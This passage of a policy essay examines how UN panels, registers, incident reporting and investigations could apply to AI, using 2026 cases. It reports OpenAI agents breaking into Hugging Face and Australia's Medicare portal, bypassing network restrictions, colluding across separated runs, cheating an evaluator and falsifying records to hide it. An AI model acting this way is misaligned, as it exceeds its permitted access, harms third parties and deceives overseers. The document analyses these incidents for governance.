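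The thematic briefs are a way round this problem. The AI Panel had planned briefs on subjects such as the environment and child safety, but the first one, *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, released on 21 September 2026, dealt with the attack on Hugging Face. It draws on disclosures by OpenAI and Hugging Face, wider research, and an investigation by METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models. According to the brief, the agents involved bypassed network restrictions, communicated between test runs that were meant to stay separate, and cheated an evaluator and tried to hide the cheating. They also compromised parts of both companies' systems, and no human directed the individual steps.

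The brief came out about two months after the attack ended and two days before the Security Council's meeting on AI, which Bengio attended. The preliminary report's data ended in May, and the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) announced in July that the first comprehensive report is due in 2027. Without the brief, governments would have gone into the September meetings with no UN assessment of the incident. By comparison, UNSCEAR reported to the Assembly two and a half years after the Fukushima nuclear accident.

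To publish quickly, the AI Panel released an "advance unedited version" and promised updates. The document did not estimate how likely a severe loss of control is or when it might happen. It reviewed practices from aviation, nuclear power and cybersecurity as options, but made no recommendations. The distinction between options and recommendations was lost in the news coverage. Global Issues ran a UN News story headlined *UN panel calls for stronger safeguards as AI agents advance* (2026), and Qinghua Lu, a member of the AI Panel, said in the press release that "we need to adapt existing safeguards and develop new ones".

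Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026) sharply criticise the brief in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*. Virginia Dignum sat on the advisory body that first recommended a scientific panel, so the objection is to the brief rather than to having a panel. They argue that the agents did what OpenAI had built them to do. They say the company gave the agents a fixed goal, removed the legitimate ways to reach it and enforced its rules weakly, so harmful shortcuts were the logical result. In their view, the brief treats a company's failure as a technical mystery about the model, when corporate liability law would already justify action.

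Tucker and colleagues also object to how the authors interpret the agents' messages, such as the claim that agents "willingly took the risk of getting no reward at all" for the benefit of the group. They argue that the messages reflect only what is plausible given the training data and the context, and so should not count as evidence of intention.

The charge that the AI Panel ignored OpenAI is overstated. In its press release, the Panel gave the lack of basic cybersecurity in OpenAI's test as the "immediate lesson", and its brief links words such as "goal" and "cheat" to corporate choices about training and deployment. But Tucker and colleagues have a good point about selection. A panel that picks its own subjects can influence governments without recommending anything, through the incident it chooses and the causes it spends the most pages on.

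### An assessment without an Assembly mandate

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which Bengio and his co-writers published in February, does similar work without a UN resolution. Britain's AI Security Institute provides the secretariat. The writers decide what the report contains, though they have national advisers. These include Antonio Krüger, head of the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence (DFKI), who represents Germany according to DFKI's *2026 International AI Safety Report published* (2026). The report covers general-purpose AI, its risks and ways to manage them, whereas the AI Panel also has to cover opportunities and effects on society.

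| Body | Evidence it uses | Who agrees to the text | Pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| UNSCEAR | Data from governments and published studies | Delegations of 31 states | Reports to the Assembly every year |
| IPCC | Existing research | Governments, line by line for the summary | Five to seven years per cycle |
| Nuclear war panel | Existing research and studies it commissions | Its 21 members | One report, due in 2027 |
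| AI Panel | Existing research | Its 40 members, by broad consensus | Yearly, with briefs in between |
| International AI Safety Report | Existing research | Its writers, with advice from national nominees | Yearly, with shorter updates |

The two AI reports are less independent than they look. Bengio helps lead both, and the AI Panel's preliminary report cites the *International AI Safety Report 2026* for some of its most important claims, including the one about developer goodwill. A government that finds the same statement in both should not treat it as two separate pieces of evidence.

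The Assembly's mandate therefore adds standing but little new evidence. All 193 member states created the AI Panel, its members come from 37 countries, and its co-chairs have to answer questions from governments that had no part in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. In return, the AI Panel accepts the military exclusion, which does not apply to that report.

### Can a panel without company data do more than repeat companies?

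The main objection to the AI Panel is that it has no access to unpublished company data and so can only repeat what companies disclose. The preliminary report provides good evidence for this, noting that even government experts depend on what developers share. It adds that outsiders usually lack the access needed to use a classifier that reads a model's internal activity, which is one promising way to detect dishonesty.

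But even public claims can be checked. Suppose the company with the training run of 3 × 10^26 FLOP reports that its model refuses 99 percent of requests for help making a pathogen, and university researchers then find that the released model refuses only 80 percent in Swahili. The AI Panel can publish the two figures together, which would give governments information the company had not disclosed. It can also explain the difference, since other research has found that models give unsafe answers more readily in languages with little training data.

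In the Hugging Face incident, the evidence came from the victim and METR as well as from OpenAI. The AI Panel can publish a list of what it could not find out, and a company named in that list every year may come under some pressure to explain itself.

This reply works for models that outsiders can test and for public incidents. It fails when a company uses a model only internally or does not disclose an alarming test result. UNSCEAR was better placed because other countries could measure fallout with their own instruments even when the government testing the bomb kept its data secret, whereas a training run leaves no comparable trace abroad.

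The Assembly could narrow the gap by letting the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI commission studies, as the nuclear war panel can. The AI Panel could then pay a laboratory to test released models in 30 languages, but it would still need a company's permission to test an unreleased one. It would still learn of many incidents only by chance. The AI Panel pointed out in its September brief that no single organisation or country sees enough incidents to identify every emerging pattern. A panel that reviews existing research cannot collect the missing cases unless companies and governments report them.

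## How states and companies report: registers, notifications and incident reports

A reporting system could collect the cases that a scientific panel misses, and the General Assembly has created several such systems by resolution. Their success has depended on who has to file, what triggers a filing, when filings are due, what they contain, who may read them and whether anybody checks them.

### Satellites, arms and military budgets

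In resolution 1721 B (XVI) of 1961, the Assembly called on states to tell the UN promptly about anything they launched into orbit, and asked the Secretary-General to keep a public register. The United States and the Soviet Union, then the only countries launching satellites, began filing the next year. A treaty that took effect in 1976 made registration compulsory for the states that ratified it. They must report the date and place of launch, the basic orbit and the object's "general function".

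States have registered well over 80 percent of all spacecraft, probably because launches are hard to hide. Radar stations and amateur astronomers track satellites, so a government gains little by leaving one out of the space register. A satellite's function is easier to hide, and governments have described spy satellites in phrases vague enough to fit a weather satellite. The register is therefore most reliable on facts that outsiders could have established without it.

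The UN General Assembly created the Register of Conventional Arms in December 1991, through resolution 46/36 L, after the Gulf War had drawn attention to how many weapons Iraq had bought. The Assembly asks every state to report each year on its imports and exports of seven types of major weapon, including tanks, combat aircraft and warships. Each sale should therefore appear twice. If the seller reports 40 tanks and the buyer reports 30, readers can see the discrepancy, but nobody is responsible for investigating it.

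The UN's disarmament office, UNODA, says that 175 states have reported to the Register at least once. Annual participation peaked at 126 states for 2001, fell below 60 in several years of the 2010s, and has since recovered to roughly 70.

Diplomats and researchers have offered several explanations for the decline. Small ministries lack staff, and reporting can lapse when the one official who knows how to fill in the form moves to another post. Governments also have more reports to write than they did in the 1990s, and some that trade no major weapons no longer file a report to say so. Other states had political reasons. Several Arab states objected that the Register left out nuclear weapons, and China stopped reporting for about a decade because the United States had listed its own arms sales to Taiwan.

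The Register has kept much of its value despite these losses because, as UNODA points out, the largest exporters report fairly consistently. When a large exporter sells to a state that does not report, the sale still appears once, in the exporter's report.

The UN General Assembly set up the military expenditure report through resolution 35/142 B in 1980. The number of governments filing peaked at 81 in 2002 and roughly halved during the 2010s. It has partly recovered, to 64 in 2023, 57 in 2024 and 62 in 2025, not counting a few late reports, according to the United Nations' *Objective information on military matters, including transparency of military expenditures* (2025). But the United States, China and Russia, which together account for more than half of the world's military spending, are not among the 62. France is the only permanent member of the Security Council on the list.

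A register of AI training runs could fail in the same way. If 120 governments declared that nobody on their territory had trained a frontier model, while the United States and China filed no declaration, the register would be almost useless despite high participation. Its founders should therefore measure success by the share of the world's AI computing power that the declarations cover.

Reporting on military budgets is not especially difficult. A government can submit a detailed table, a simpler one or a single figure, or file a "nil report" if it spent nothing. In 2025 the Secretariat sent a request in February and reminders in March and April, and held an online workshop with the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), but 15 of the 62 reports still came in after the 30 April deadline. At an earlier workshop, according to UNODA, SIPRI's experts showed officials how to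 prepare a report from budget documents their governments had already published, so secrecy is unlikely to be the main obstacle for those countries. UNODA (2025) also asked governments to explain why they do not report. This seems sensible, though governments that do not report may well leave this request unanswered too.

Nobody at the UN verifies the figures. UNODA's *Military Expenditures* describes publication as a way to encourage others to check them. The 2025 list shows why such checks are needed. Kuwait, which has a fleet of fighter jets, is among the eight states with nil reports. Somebody may have ticked the wrong box, but the entry still went into an official UN document.

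Voluntary reporting can increase over time. In the 1980s, members of the treaty banning biological weapons agreed to exchange yearly reports on matters such as high-security laboratories and unusual disease outbreaks. The number of reports rose from 17 in 1987 to a record 113 in 2024, according to the United Nations' *Report of the Secretary-General on the Work of the Organization 2025* (2025). Since 2007, a small support unit in Geneva has reminded these states to file and helped them do so, which has probably contributed to the increase.

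Many states miss reports even when they have a legal duty to file them. The Arms Trade Treaty of 2013 requires its parties to report their arms transfers every year, but only 63 percent of them have submitted every report they owe.

### A contact directory and a severity scale

Yearly reports are too slow for emergencies. For cyberattacks, UN members agreed on a global directory of points of contact, which opened in May 2024 after several years of negotiation in an Assembly working group. Each participating state names a diplomat and a technical specialist whom other states can contact. More than 100 states have joined. The Secretariat sends test messages to check whether the contacts respond, because officials change jobs and entries can go out of date. Joining does not oblige a state to disclose an attack or answer questions about one.

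The IAEA and the OECD's nuclear agency introduced the International Nuclear Event Scale in 1990 so that people who receive an alert can tell how serious the event is. The scale runs from level 1, an anomaly, to level 7, a major accident such as Chernobyl, and each level is meant to be about ten times as severe as the one below. National authorities use it voluntarily and rate their own events. The IAEA asks them to share information about any event at level 2 or above within 24 hours.

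Self-rating is a weakness, though early ratings can also be wrong when officials act in good faith. The Japanese authorities first rated the Fukushima accident at level 4 in March 2011, raised it to 5 within a week, and raised it again to 7 a month after the earthquake. An AI scale would also need provisional ratings that officials could revise without embarrassment.

Designers of an AI scale would struggle to find a measure as convenient as radiation dose. But the nuclear scale also covers events that harmed nobody and released no radiation, if enough layers of protection failed, and an AI scale could do the same. An agent that escaped its test environment, evaded monitoring and entered a hospital's network would then rate highly even if it did nothing there. A scale based only on injuries or financial loss would rate that event at zero.

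### What an AI register and an incident report would contain

A form for registering large training runs would need to include at least the developer's name, the location of the data centres, the planned start and end dates, the expected training compute, and an official or employee who can answer questions. After the run, the developer would add the actual compute and the results of its safety tests. The developer would also have to report abandoned runs, because otherwise a company could avoid the register by claiming that it had abandoned a run.

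The event that triggers the duty to file matters as much as the form itself. The 90-day run from the earlier example uses about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP a day, so it would pass a threshold of 10^25 FLOP after three days and one of 10^26 after about a month. If filing were required only once the run crossed the higher threshold, a third of the work would be done before the UN heard about it. Requiring developers to file when they plan a run would give earlier notice, but companies change their plans, so the register would also contain runs that never took place.

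Only governments can file the UN's military expenditure report, but companies hold most of the information about AI. A UN register could accept declarations directly from companies or rely on governments to collect and forward them. The second method requires a national reporting law. A US executive order of October 2023 required companies to report training runs above 10^26 FLOP, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025.

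Companies would have to report an incident in two stages. The first notice, due within hours or days, might give only the time of the event, the model involved, the affected systems and countries, and whether the danger continues. A fuller report would follow, covering the cause, the safeguards that failed and the repairs. If the deadline applied only to the full report, companies would either wait until they understood everything or guess.

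### The duties now in law

The European Union's AI Act requires both notifications and incident reports. A developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks after a general-purpose model reaches 10^25 FLOP or the developer learns that it will. The Act presumes that such models pose "systemic risk", and their developers must also report serious incidents to the Commission's AI Office "without undue delay".

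The Act does not define that phrase in days, but a voluntary code of practice does. Developers that signed it, including OpenAI, promised to send a first report within two days if their model causes a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five days if it causes a serious cybersecurity breach, ten if it causes a death, and 15 if it causes other serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment. Each period starts when the developer learns that its model was involved.

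California's law on frontier AI took effect in January 2026 and applies to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP. They must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If somebody is in imminent danger of death or serious injury, they must alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours. The law's narrow definition of an incident covers deaths and injuries from stolen model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) or from loss of control, and harm from a catastrophic risk. It also covers a model that deceives its own developer to escape controls, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

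New York's law takes effect on 1 January 2027. Its final version largely follows California's but shortens the reporting deadline to 72 hours after the developer determines that an incident has occurred. Reports will go to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services.

### The Australian Medicare portal

The OpenAI agent's entry into an Australian government database is a good test of these rules because the parliament has published almost 100 pages of official emails and text messages about it. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) sets out the timeline from those documents.

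OpenAI had asked the agent, an internal model without the usual safeguards of its public models, to research medical spending. The agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. It then broke into the statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, between about 4 and 5 a.m. on 19 June Australian time (18 June in the United States). According to OpenAI's later email, the agent found a way to run commands on the server without an account or password. It read internal program files and settings, and created a small test file. The portal holds aggregate statistics, and OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records.

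The Australian authorities did not notice when an OpenAI agent breached the country's Medicare portal. OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by 12 August, in a review of what the company called "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". This wider review began partly because of the attack on Hugging Face, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI AI Agent Breaches Australia's Medicare Portal*.

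OpenAI emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, at 2.42am on 10 September to report that its agent had breached Medicare's systems. It sent the email to an address for public tip-offs, where staff first saw it almost 36 hours later. They confirmed the vulnerability on 15 September, and the prime minister's office learned of it nine days after the email. Anthony Albanese, the prime minister, complained publicly that OpenAI had taken until 10 September to notify the government, and said his government would also examine why its own systems had missed the intrusion (Jose and Thomas, 2026, *Albanese calls OpenAI agent’s Medicare breach ‘unacceptable’*). He disclosed the breach on the same day that company chiefs called for incident reporting at a Security Council meeting.

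The table takes 12 August as the date of discovery, although OpenAI may have known slightly earlier.

| Rule | Deadline and starting point | Recipient | Latest date for the Medicare case |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice, cybersecurity breach | 5 days after the developer learns of its model's involvement | The Commission's AI Office | 17 August, if the rule applies |
| California | 15 days after discovery | Office of Emergency Services | 27 August, but probably no duty to report |
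| New York, from 2027 | 72 hours after the developer determines that an incident occurred | Department of Financial Services | 15 August if the law had been in force, but probably no duty to report |

OpenAI's notice of 10 September came after all three dates, but the company probably did not break any of these rules. The EU's Act generally exempts research and testing before a model's release, and the harm occurred in Australia. California's definition does not seem to fit either, since nobody was hurt and the agent bypassed the portal's controls rather than deceiving OpenAI. The agents in the Hugging Face incident come closer to that definition because they hid their cheating from an evaluator. New York's law would probably give the same result.

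Shorter deadlines would have made less difference than the public anger suggests. The email came 83 days after the intrusion, and 54 of those days passed before the date by which OpenAI had recorded the intrusion. Counting from that date, Australia would have been notified 26 days earlier under New York's 72-hour deadline and 14 days earlier under California's 15-day deadline. No deadline that starts at discovery could have shortened the first 54 days. That would require a rule obliging developers to monitor their agents, keep the logs and search them regularly.

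The rules also require notice to too few recipients. Even if all of them had applied, OpenAI could have complied by notifying authorities in Brussels, Sacramento and New York, without telling the country whose server its agent had entered. An international system could fill this gap better than any national law. The developer or its government would notify a UN office, which would immediately forward the notice to the affected state through something like the cyber contact directory. Australia would then have received the warning at a staffed desk rather than in a public inbox.

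The Australian government is considering AI safety legislation for 2027. But a duty to report under Australian law would be hard to enforce against a company abroad, and AI agents can enter servers in dozens of countries that have no such law.

### The channel between the United States and China

The United States and China, which have most of the world's AI computing power, have begun to build a notification system outside the UN. ABC News' *Bessent* (2026) reported on 21 September that Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, had said Washington was proposing such a system for incidents that could threaten national security. Four days later, at the end of Xi Jinping's visit to Washington, the White House announced that both governments had agreed to a "bilateral communication channel" and a regular dialogue on risks and benefits.

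ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two official statements. They are nearly identical, except that the American one uses "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term, where the Chinese one uses "AI". If the two sides mean different systems, one government could decide that an incident with an ordinary AI agent falls outside the agreement.

Neither side had defined an incident. According to InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026), the announcement also left open when the channel would start and what information the governments would share. Experts interviewed in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* suggested different thresholds. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, thought a likely trigger would be an agent accessing websites in either country without authorisation. Kyle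 Chan of the Brookings Institution expected the channel to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. If OpenAI's agent had entered a Chinese health portal in the same way, Triolo's threshold would have required a call to Beijing, but Chan's probably would not have.

Triolo also pointed out that each government would first need a domestic system that requires its companies to report. Without one, the US government would have had nothing to pass on through the channel about the Medicare breach until OpenAI chose to disclose it.

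On 10 November, Bessent said the two sides expected to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, and repeated that they had agreed on a direct channel for alerts about serious incidents (The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026)). A week later, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026), public statements still did not specify who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

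Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, three days after the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to certain advanced chips. According to the Chinese account of the meeting, the two countries would cooperate more on AI, but The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reported no major breakthrough. Bessent later said that the two presidents had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions made with AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks includes this agreement, so other governments have no written commitment to hold them to.

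Through a private channel, two governments can discuss a possible attack on critical infrastructure within minutes, and more frankly than in a UN register that 191 other states can read. But the Center on International Cooperation calls the agreement narrow, and it gives countries such as Australia no warning. The Assembly could ask both governments to send the UN a short summary after each emergency. They might refuse, but the request would not interfere with the channel.

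### Secrecy, usefulness and candour

Public reports are easier to check because journalists, researchers and rival governments can compare them with other evidence, as they do with arms sales. But public reports must leave out whatever the filer needs to protect, and states use the option to report confidentially when they have it. Nearly a third of recent reports under the Arms Trade Treaty are open only to the treaty's secretariat and members. The Stimson Center (2025), an American research institute that studies these reports, could therefore analyze only the public ones.

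Some secrecy about AI incidents is necessary at first. OpenAI's email explained how an outsider could run instructions on a government server, and publishing it before Services Australia had repaired the fault would have invited others to try. The affected state should receive such details immediately. A UN office could send them to that state alone and publish a shorter account after, say, 90 days, or later if the repair takes longer.

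California is more cautious about publishing incident reports. It exempts them from its public records law and, from 2027, will publish yearly summaries without companies' names. Anonymity works when thousands of hospitals report infections, but only a handful of companies build frontier models. Readers will often guess which company was involved, and if they can't, they won't know whether one company caused most of the incidents. Naming the company after a delay seems better to me than withholding its name permanently.

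The more serious objection is that reporting duties may discourage companies from looking for problems. OpenAI discovered the Medicare breach by searching its old logs. If a company expects each discovery to bring a fine, a hostile news story and a parliamentary inquiry, its lawyers may advise against searching. Maurice Chiodo, a mathematician at Cambridge who studies existential risk, told Jose and Thomas that policymakers should first enforce existing laws, including those against unauthorised access to computers. That is reasonable, because a company shouldn't escape the law by giving the task to an AI agent. But enforcing those laws could also turn an honest incident report into evidence in a criminal case.

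Aviation has a partial solution. Since 1976, American pilots, controllers and mechanics have been able to send confidential reports of unsafe events to NASA, which removes their names and has no power to punish them. The aviation regulator generally waives its penalty for an unintentional violation if the person reported it within ten days. The arrangement excludes crimes and accidents. It has produced a very large number of reports of near misses that would otherwise have remained unknown outside the cockpit.

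A pilot who reports a mistake risks losing a licence and usually gains nothing by repeating the mistake, whereas an AI company may profit from running agents with too few controls. Protection should therefore cover prompt reporting but not the conduct reported. A regulator could reduce the fine for a company that searched its logs and reported within three days, and increase it for one that knew and waited. Victims should also be able to file reports, as importers do with the arms register, because a company that stays silent then risks someone else reporting first. The General Assembly could build this double filing into a UN system by resolution, but it could not promise reduced penalties, which only national lawmakers, regulators and courts can grant.

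## How an investigation works after a suspected breach

An incident report gives only the filer's account, so a government that doubts it needs someone else to establish the facts. The UN can investigate alleged attacks with chemical or biological weapons through the Secretary-General's Mechanism. It rests on General Assembly resolutions rather than a treaty, so it is the closest existing model for a UN investigation of an AI incident.

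### From an accusation to a report

The 1925 Geneva Protocol bans the use of chemical and biological weapons in war but provides no way to investigate violations. In 1982, after the United States had accused the Soviet Union and its allies of using toxins in Southeast Asia and Afghanistan, the General Assembly adopted resolution 37/98 D over Soviet opposition, asking the Secretary-General to investigate alleged violations with the help of experts.

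The Assembly repeated the request in 1987 in resolution 42/37 C, this time without a vote. By then Iraq had been using chemical weapons against Iran for several years. According to UNODA's *Key Documents for the Secretary-General’s Mechanism*, the resolution also asked for technical guidelines and for lists of qualified experts. The Security Council added its support in 1988.

An investigation starts when a member state, which need not be the victim, reports an alleged attack to the Secretary-General. He asks the accuser for details through a standard questionnaire and decides whether the evidence justifies sending a team. The Security Council does not vote on this decision, so no permanent member can veto it.

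The Mechanism has no investigators of its own. UNODA's *Secretary-General’s Mechanism for Investigation of Alleged Use of Chemical and Biological Weapons* explains that governments nominate experts and laboratories for a roster, and the Secretary-General calls on them at short notice. This costs little between crises, but the experts have other jobs and get very little practice. UNODA's *Past UNSGM Investigations of the Secretary-General’s Mechanism* lists investigations under the current guidelines only in Mozambique (1992), Azerbaijan (1992) and Syria (2013).

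The team also needs permission to enter, because the Assembly cannot override a state's refusal. A victim state often has good reason to grant it. In 1984 the Secretary-General sent four specialists to Iran at Iran's request, and they found mustard gas and the nerve agent tabun. Iraq's consent was unnecessary because the evidence was in Iran.

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which implements the treaty banning chemical weapons, has investigated alleged chemical attacks in member countries since 1997. The Mechanism still covers the few countries that have not joined the treaty. It is also the only international means of investigating the alleged use of biological weapons, as the German peace research institute PRIF (2026) points out.

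### Syria in 2013

On 20 March 2013 Syria's government asked Ban Ki-moon, then Secretary-General, to investigate a rocket attack on Khan Al Asal, near Aleppo. It said rebels had fired poison gas there the day before and killed 25 people. Ban set up a mission on 21 March. The same day, France and Britain asked him to investigate other alleged attacks, including one in Homs.

Syria wanted the team to look only at Khan Al Asal. UN officials insisted that Ban had to consider every credible allegation from any member state, according to the mission's final report in the United Nations' *Identical letters dated 13 December 2013 from the Secretary-General* (2013). An advance team waited in Cyprus for five weeks. The two sides settled the terms only in mid-August, and the investigators reached Damascus on 18 August, 150 days after Ban had set up the mission. They had permission to stay for 14 days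 and planned to examine three alleged attacks.

During those months, the investigators interviewed witnesses in Turkey and observed the autopsy of a woman from Saraqueb, a Syrian town where a helicopter had reportedly dropped gas. Most of the organ samples showed signs of exposure to sarin, a nerve agent. The team never reached Saraqueb, so its best evidence about that attack came from neighbouring Turkey.

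On 21 August, three days after the investigators arrived in Damascus, rockets carrying sarin killed hundreds of people in the Ghouta suburbs. Dozens of governments asked Ban to send the team there. The team still needed an understanding with the Syrian government and separate arrangements with the rebels. These produced a ceasefire of five hours a day from 26 to 29 August.

According to Time, UN inspectors in Ghouta drew their evidence from rocket remnants, contaminated surroundings, interviews, survivors' symptoms, and blood and urine tests. RFE/RL reported that UN Secretary-General Ban Ki-moon told the Security Council that 85 percent of the blood samples had tested positive for sarin. The United Nations (2013) published the findings on 16 September, less than four weeks after the attack.

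The samples convinced many governments partly because the team maintained a chain of custody, meaning it could account for them at every moment. Team members witnessed and recorded each sample being taken, sealed it and supervised its transport to a preparatory laboratory. There they checked the seal, divided the sample, resealed the parts and sent them to OPCW-designated laboratories. A receipt accompanied every handover. If two laboratories find sarin independently, a mistake or tampering at one of them can't explain both results.

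The team applied the same rule to evidence from governments. Russia gave it a report on sarin found in soil and other samples from Khan Al Asal, and France gave it a similar report on samples from Saraqueb. The team read both reports but did not rely on the samples, because it could not verify their chain of custody.

The evidence from Khan Al Asal was much weaker than that from Ghouta. The fighting kept the team away, and after six months any samples would have proved almost nothing. The Syrian government could not find the blood samples it had taken from victims. The investigators therefore had to rely on interviews, medical records and the pattern of illness, which pointed to a chemical in the same family as sarin. In all, they investigated seven of the 16 reported attacks and concluded that somebody had used chemical weapons in five.

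### Who was responsible

The investigators did not say who had carried out any of these attacks, because their mandate was only to determine whether chemical weapons had been used. Britain, France and the United States said the Ghouta report left no doubt about the Syrian government's guilt. Syria and Russia blamed the rebels. Some outside analysts used the report's data on the direction of two rockets to trace them to an army base, but others disputed their calculations.

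The Assembly resolutions behind the Mechanism did not prevent it from saying who had used the weapons. In 1986, a UN team stated that Iraqi forces had used chemical weapons against Iranian forces. But that team was investigating a war between two armies, whereas in Syria several armed groups were fighting over the same suburbs.

In August 2015 the Security Council created a joint investigation by the OPCW and the UN. Its task, according to UNODA's *Final Report of the UNODA Project to Identify Lessons Learned*, was to identify the perpetrators of chemical attacks in Syria "to the greatest extent feasible". The investigation found the Syrian government responsible for four attacks, including one with sarin in April 2017, and the Islamic State group responsible for two. In November 2017 Russia, Syria's ally, vetoed a renewal of the investigation's mandate, according to UN News' *Proof of chemical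 weapons use in Syria*.

OPCW members voted 82 to 24 in June 2018 to let the organisation itself identify perpetrators. Russia objected but had no veto there. The organisation later attributed several more attacks to the Syrian air force.

### Collecting evidence from outside Syria

The General Assembly had meanwhile found a way to pursue individual responsibility without Syria's consent. Russia and China had vetoed a referral of Syria to the International Criminal Court in 2014. On 21 December 2016 the Assembly voted 105 to 15, with 52 abstentions, to adopt resolution 71/248, which created a body to collect and preserve evidence of the most serious crimes committed in Syria.

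Its staff work from Geneva. They interview witnesses who have fled, and gather videos, satellite images and official documents that others have smuggled out. They record where each item came from, analyse who commanded which forces, and prepare files for prosecutors in countries whose courts can try crimes committed abroad. The Syrian government never let them in. The body's head first visited Damascus in December 2024, after that government fell.

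Russia argued that the Assembly had exceeded its powers, because preparing criminal cases is a prosecutor's work and the Assembly cannot give a subsidiary organ prosecutorial powers that it does not have itself. Russia also cited Syria's lack of consent and the Charter's limits on Assembly recommendations while the Security Council is handling a conflict.

Supporters of the resolution, led by Liechtenstein, replied that the body cannot charge, arrest or judge anyone. It can only ask for evidence, and a national prosecutor decides whether to use it. The International Court of Justice had also accepted, in its 1954 opinion on the UN's staff tribunal, that a subsidiary organ may judge cases even though the Assembly cannot. The supporters have the better argument, since the body exercises no power over Syria or any suspect, but nobody has asked the Court to decide the point.

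An AI evidence body would have a similar legal basis. If a company or its government refused to cooperate, the body could collect the victims' server logs, testimony from former employees and records that cloud providers were legally free to share. It could pass this evidence to regulators or courts with the power to demand the rest. Australia could let investigators examine the Medicare server that OpenAI's agent entered, just as Iran admitted specialists in 1984. The investigators would learn what the agent did to the server, but not what instructions it had received or why OpenAI's staff missed the intrusion.

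### The attack on Hugging Face

The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face shows what an investigation can achieve when the developer cooperates. Between 11 and 13 July, OpenAI's agents broke into parts of Hugging Face's systems while OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of several models. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full abilities.

Hugging Face disclosed an intrusion on 16 July without knowing that OpenAI's agents were behind it. OpenAI says in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that its monitoring raised an alert on 19 July and that the company connected the two events the next day. It informed Hugging Face and made its role public on 21 July.

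OpenAI (2026) put the internal review under its Safety and Security Committee and hired outside advisers, including the cybersecurity company CrowdStrike. It also brought in METR and Redwood Research, a group that studies how to keep AI systems under control. On 26 August OpenAI published a 37-page technical report, and the two research groups published a separate 91-page analysis, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

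OpenAI's report includes some facts that embarrass the company. OpenAI acknowledges that one of its teams saw agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet in late May. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert about related activity, and the on-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop.

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes in unusual detail the terms that the outsiders and OpenAI agreed on 29 July for their work. Three researchers spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. They had seven agreed questions, one of them added at OpenAI's request, about events between 26 June and 13 July. They took no payment but used about $400,000 of free access to OpenAI's models for their analysis.

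OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the text and limited direct quotations of the agents' reasoning to 30. The researchers kept the right to describe these terms and to state at the top of the text whether the cuts mattered. They wrote there that OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where noted.

| Question | What the outsiders reported | Limit on the answer |
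|---|---|---|
| How many agents took part? | About 1,200 exchanged messages and about 700 joined the attack | They lacked a small share of the records |
| What did the agents want? | Mainly to learn how the test was scored so that they could cheat | An AI model selected and summarised much of the evidence |
| Did agents falsify records? | Yes, in over 7 percent of the transcripts, but only in small and obvious trials | They could not rule out better-hidden changes |
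| Would the main model do worse elsewhere? | No answer | The question was outside the agreement, and they could not run the model |
| How did training produce this behaviour? | No answer | The question was outside the agreement |
| Did OpenAI respond adequately? | No answer | The question was outside the agreement |

The published accounts differ somewhat on the agents' motive. OpenAI calls the search for solutions online a primary driver of the incident. METR concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to understand the scoring rather than to steal answers. OpenAI also discusses the scoring, so the difference is partly one of emphasis, but governments with only one report would not have known about it.

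OpenAI goes further than the outside researchers in explaining the causes, attributing the agents' behaviour partly to training that had rewarded similar cheating. This may well be right, but readers have to take the company's word for it. The researchers did not see OpenAI's report before publication and were not tasked with confirming it. Their investigation also excluded the earlier messages between agents during training and the compromise of OpenAI's own systems after 13 July (Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*).

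A reader commenting on the LessWrong version of *Brief independent investigation of agents behavior reasoning* objected that the researchers had no access to the model behind 95 percent of the activity and relied on one of the models involved to read the transcripts. This criticism of the method is sound, and METR accepts most of it. The reader also compared the exercise to a cover-up, which is unfair because the researchers published these limits themselves. Another reader noted that OpenAI had let the researchers return twice for more data.

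### What a UN investigation of an AI incident would need

Investigators would need **complete, unaltered logs**. Without them, they could easily work from a misleading selection, as the Hugging Face case shows. By their second visit, the researchers had about 285 transcripts. To test whether these were complete, they drew 100 messages at random from the agents' exchanges. Fifteen concerned the attack, and the researchers could match only three of those to an agent in their transcripts.

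That is 20 percent, though with so few messages the true share could plausibly have been between about 4 and 48 percent. OpenAI repeated the test on about 300 messages and found a share of roughly 30 percent. It then supplied a larger set of transcripts, which brought the total to about 1,300 and coverage to just over 90 percent. The researchers had warned in their draft that important events might be missing, and OpenAI may have supplied the data to keep that warning from being published.

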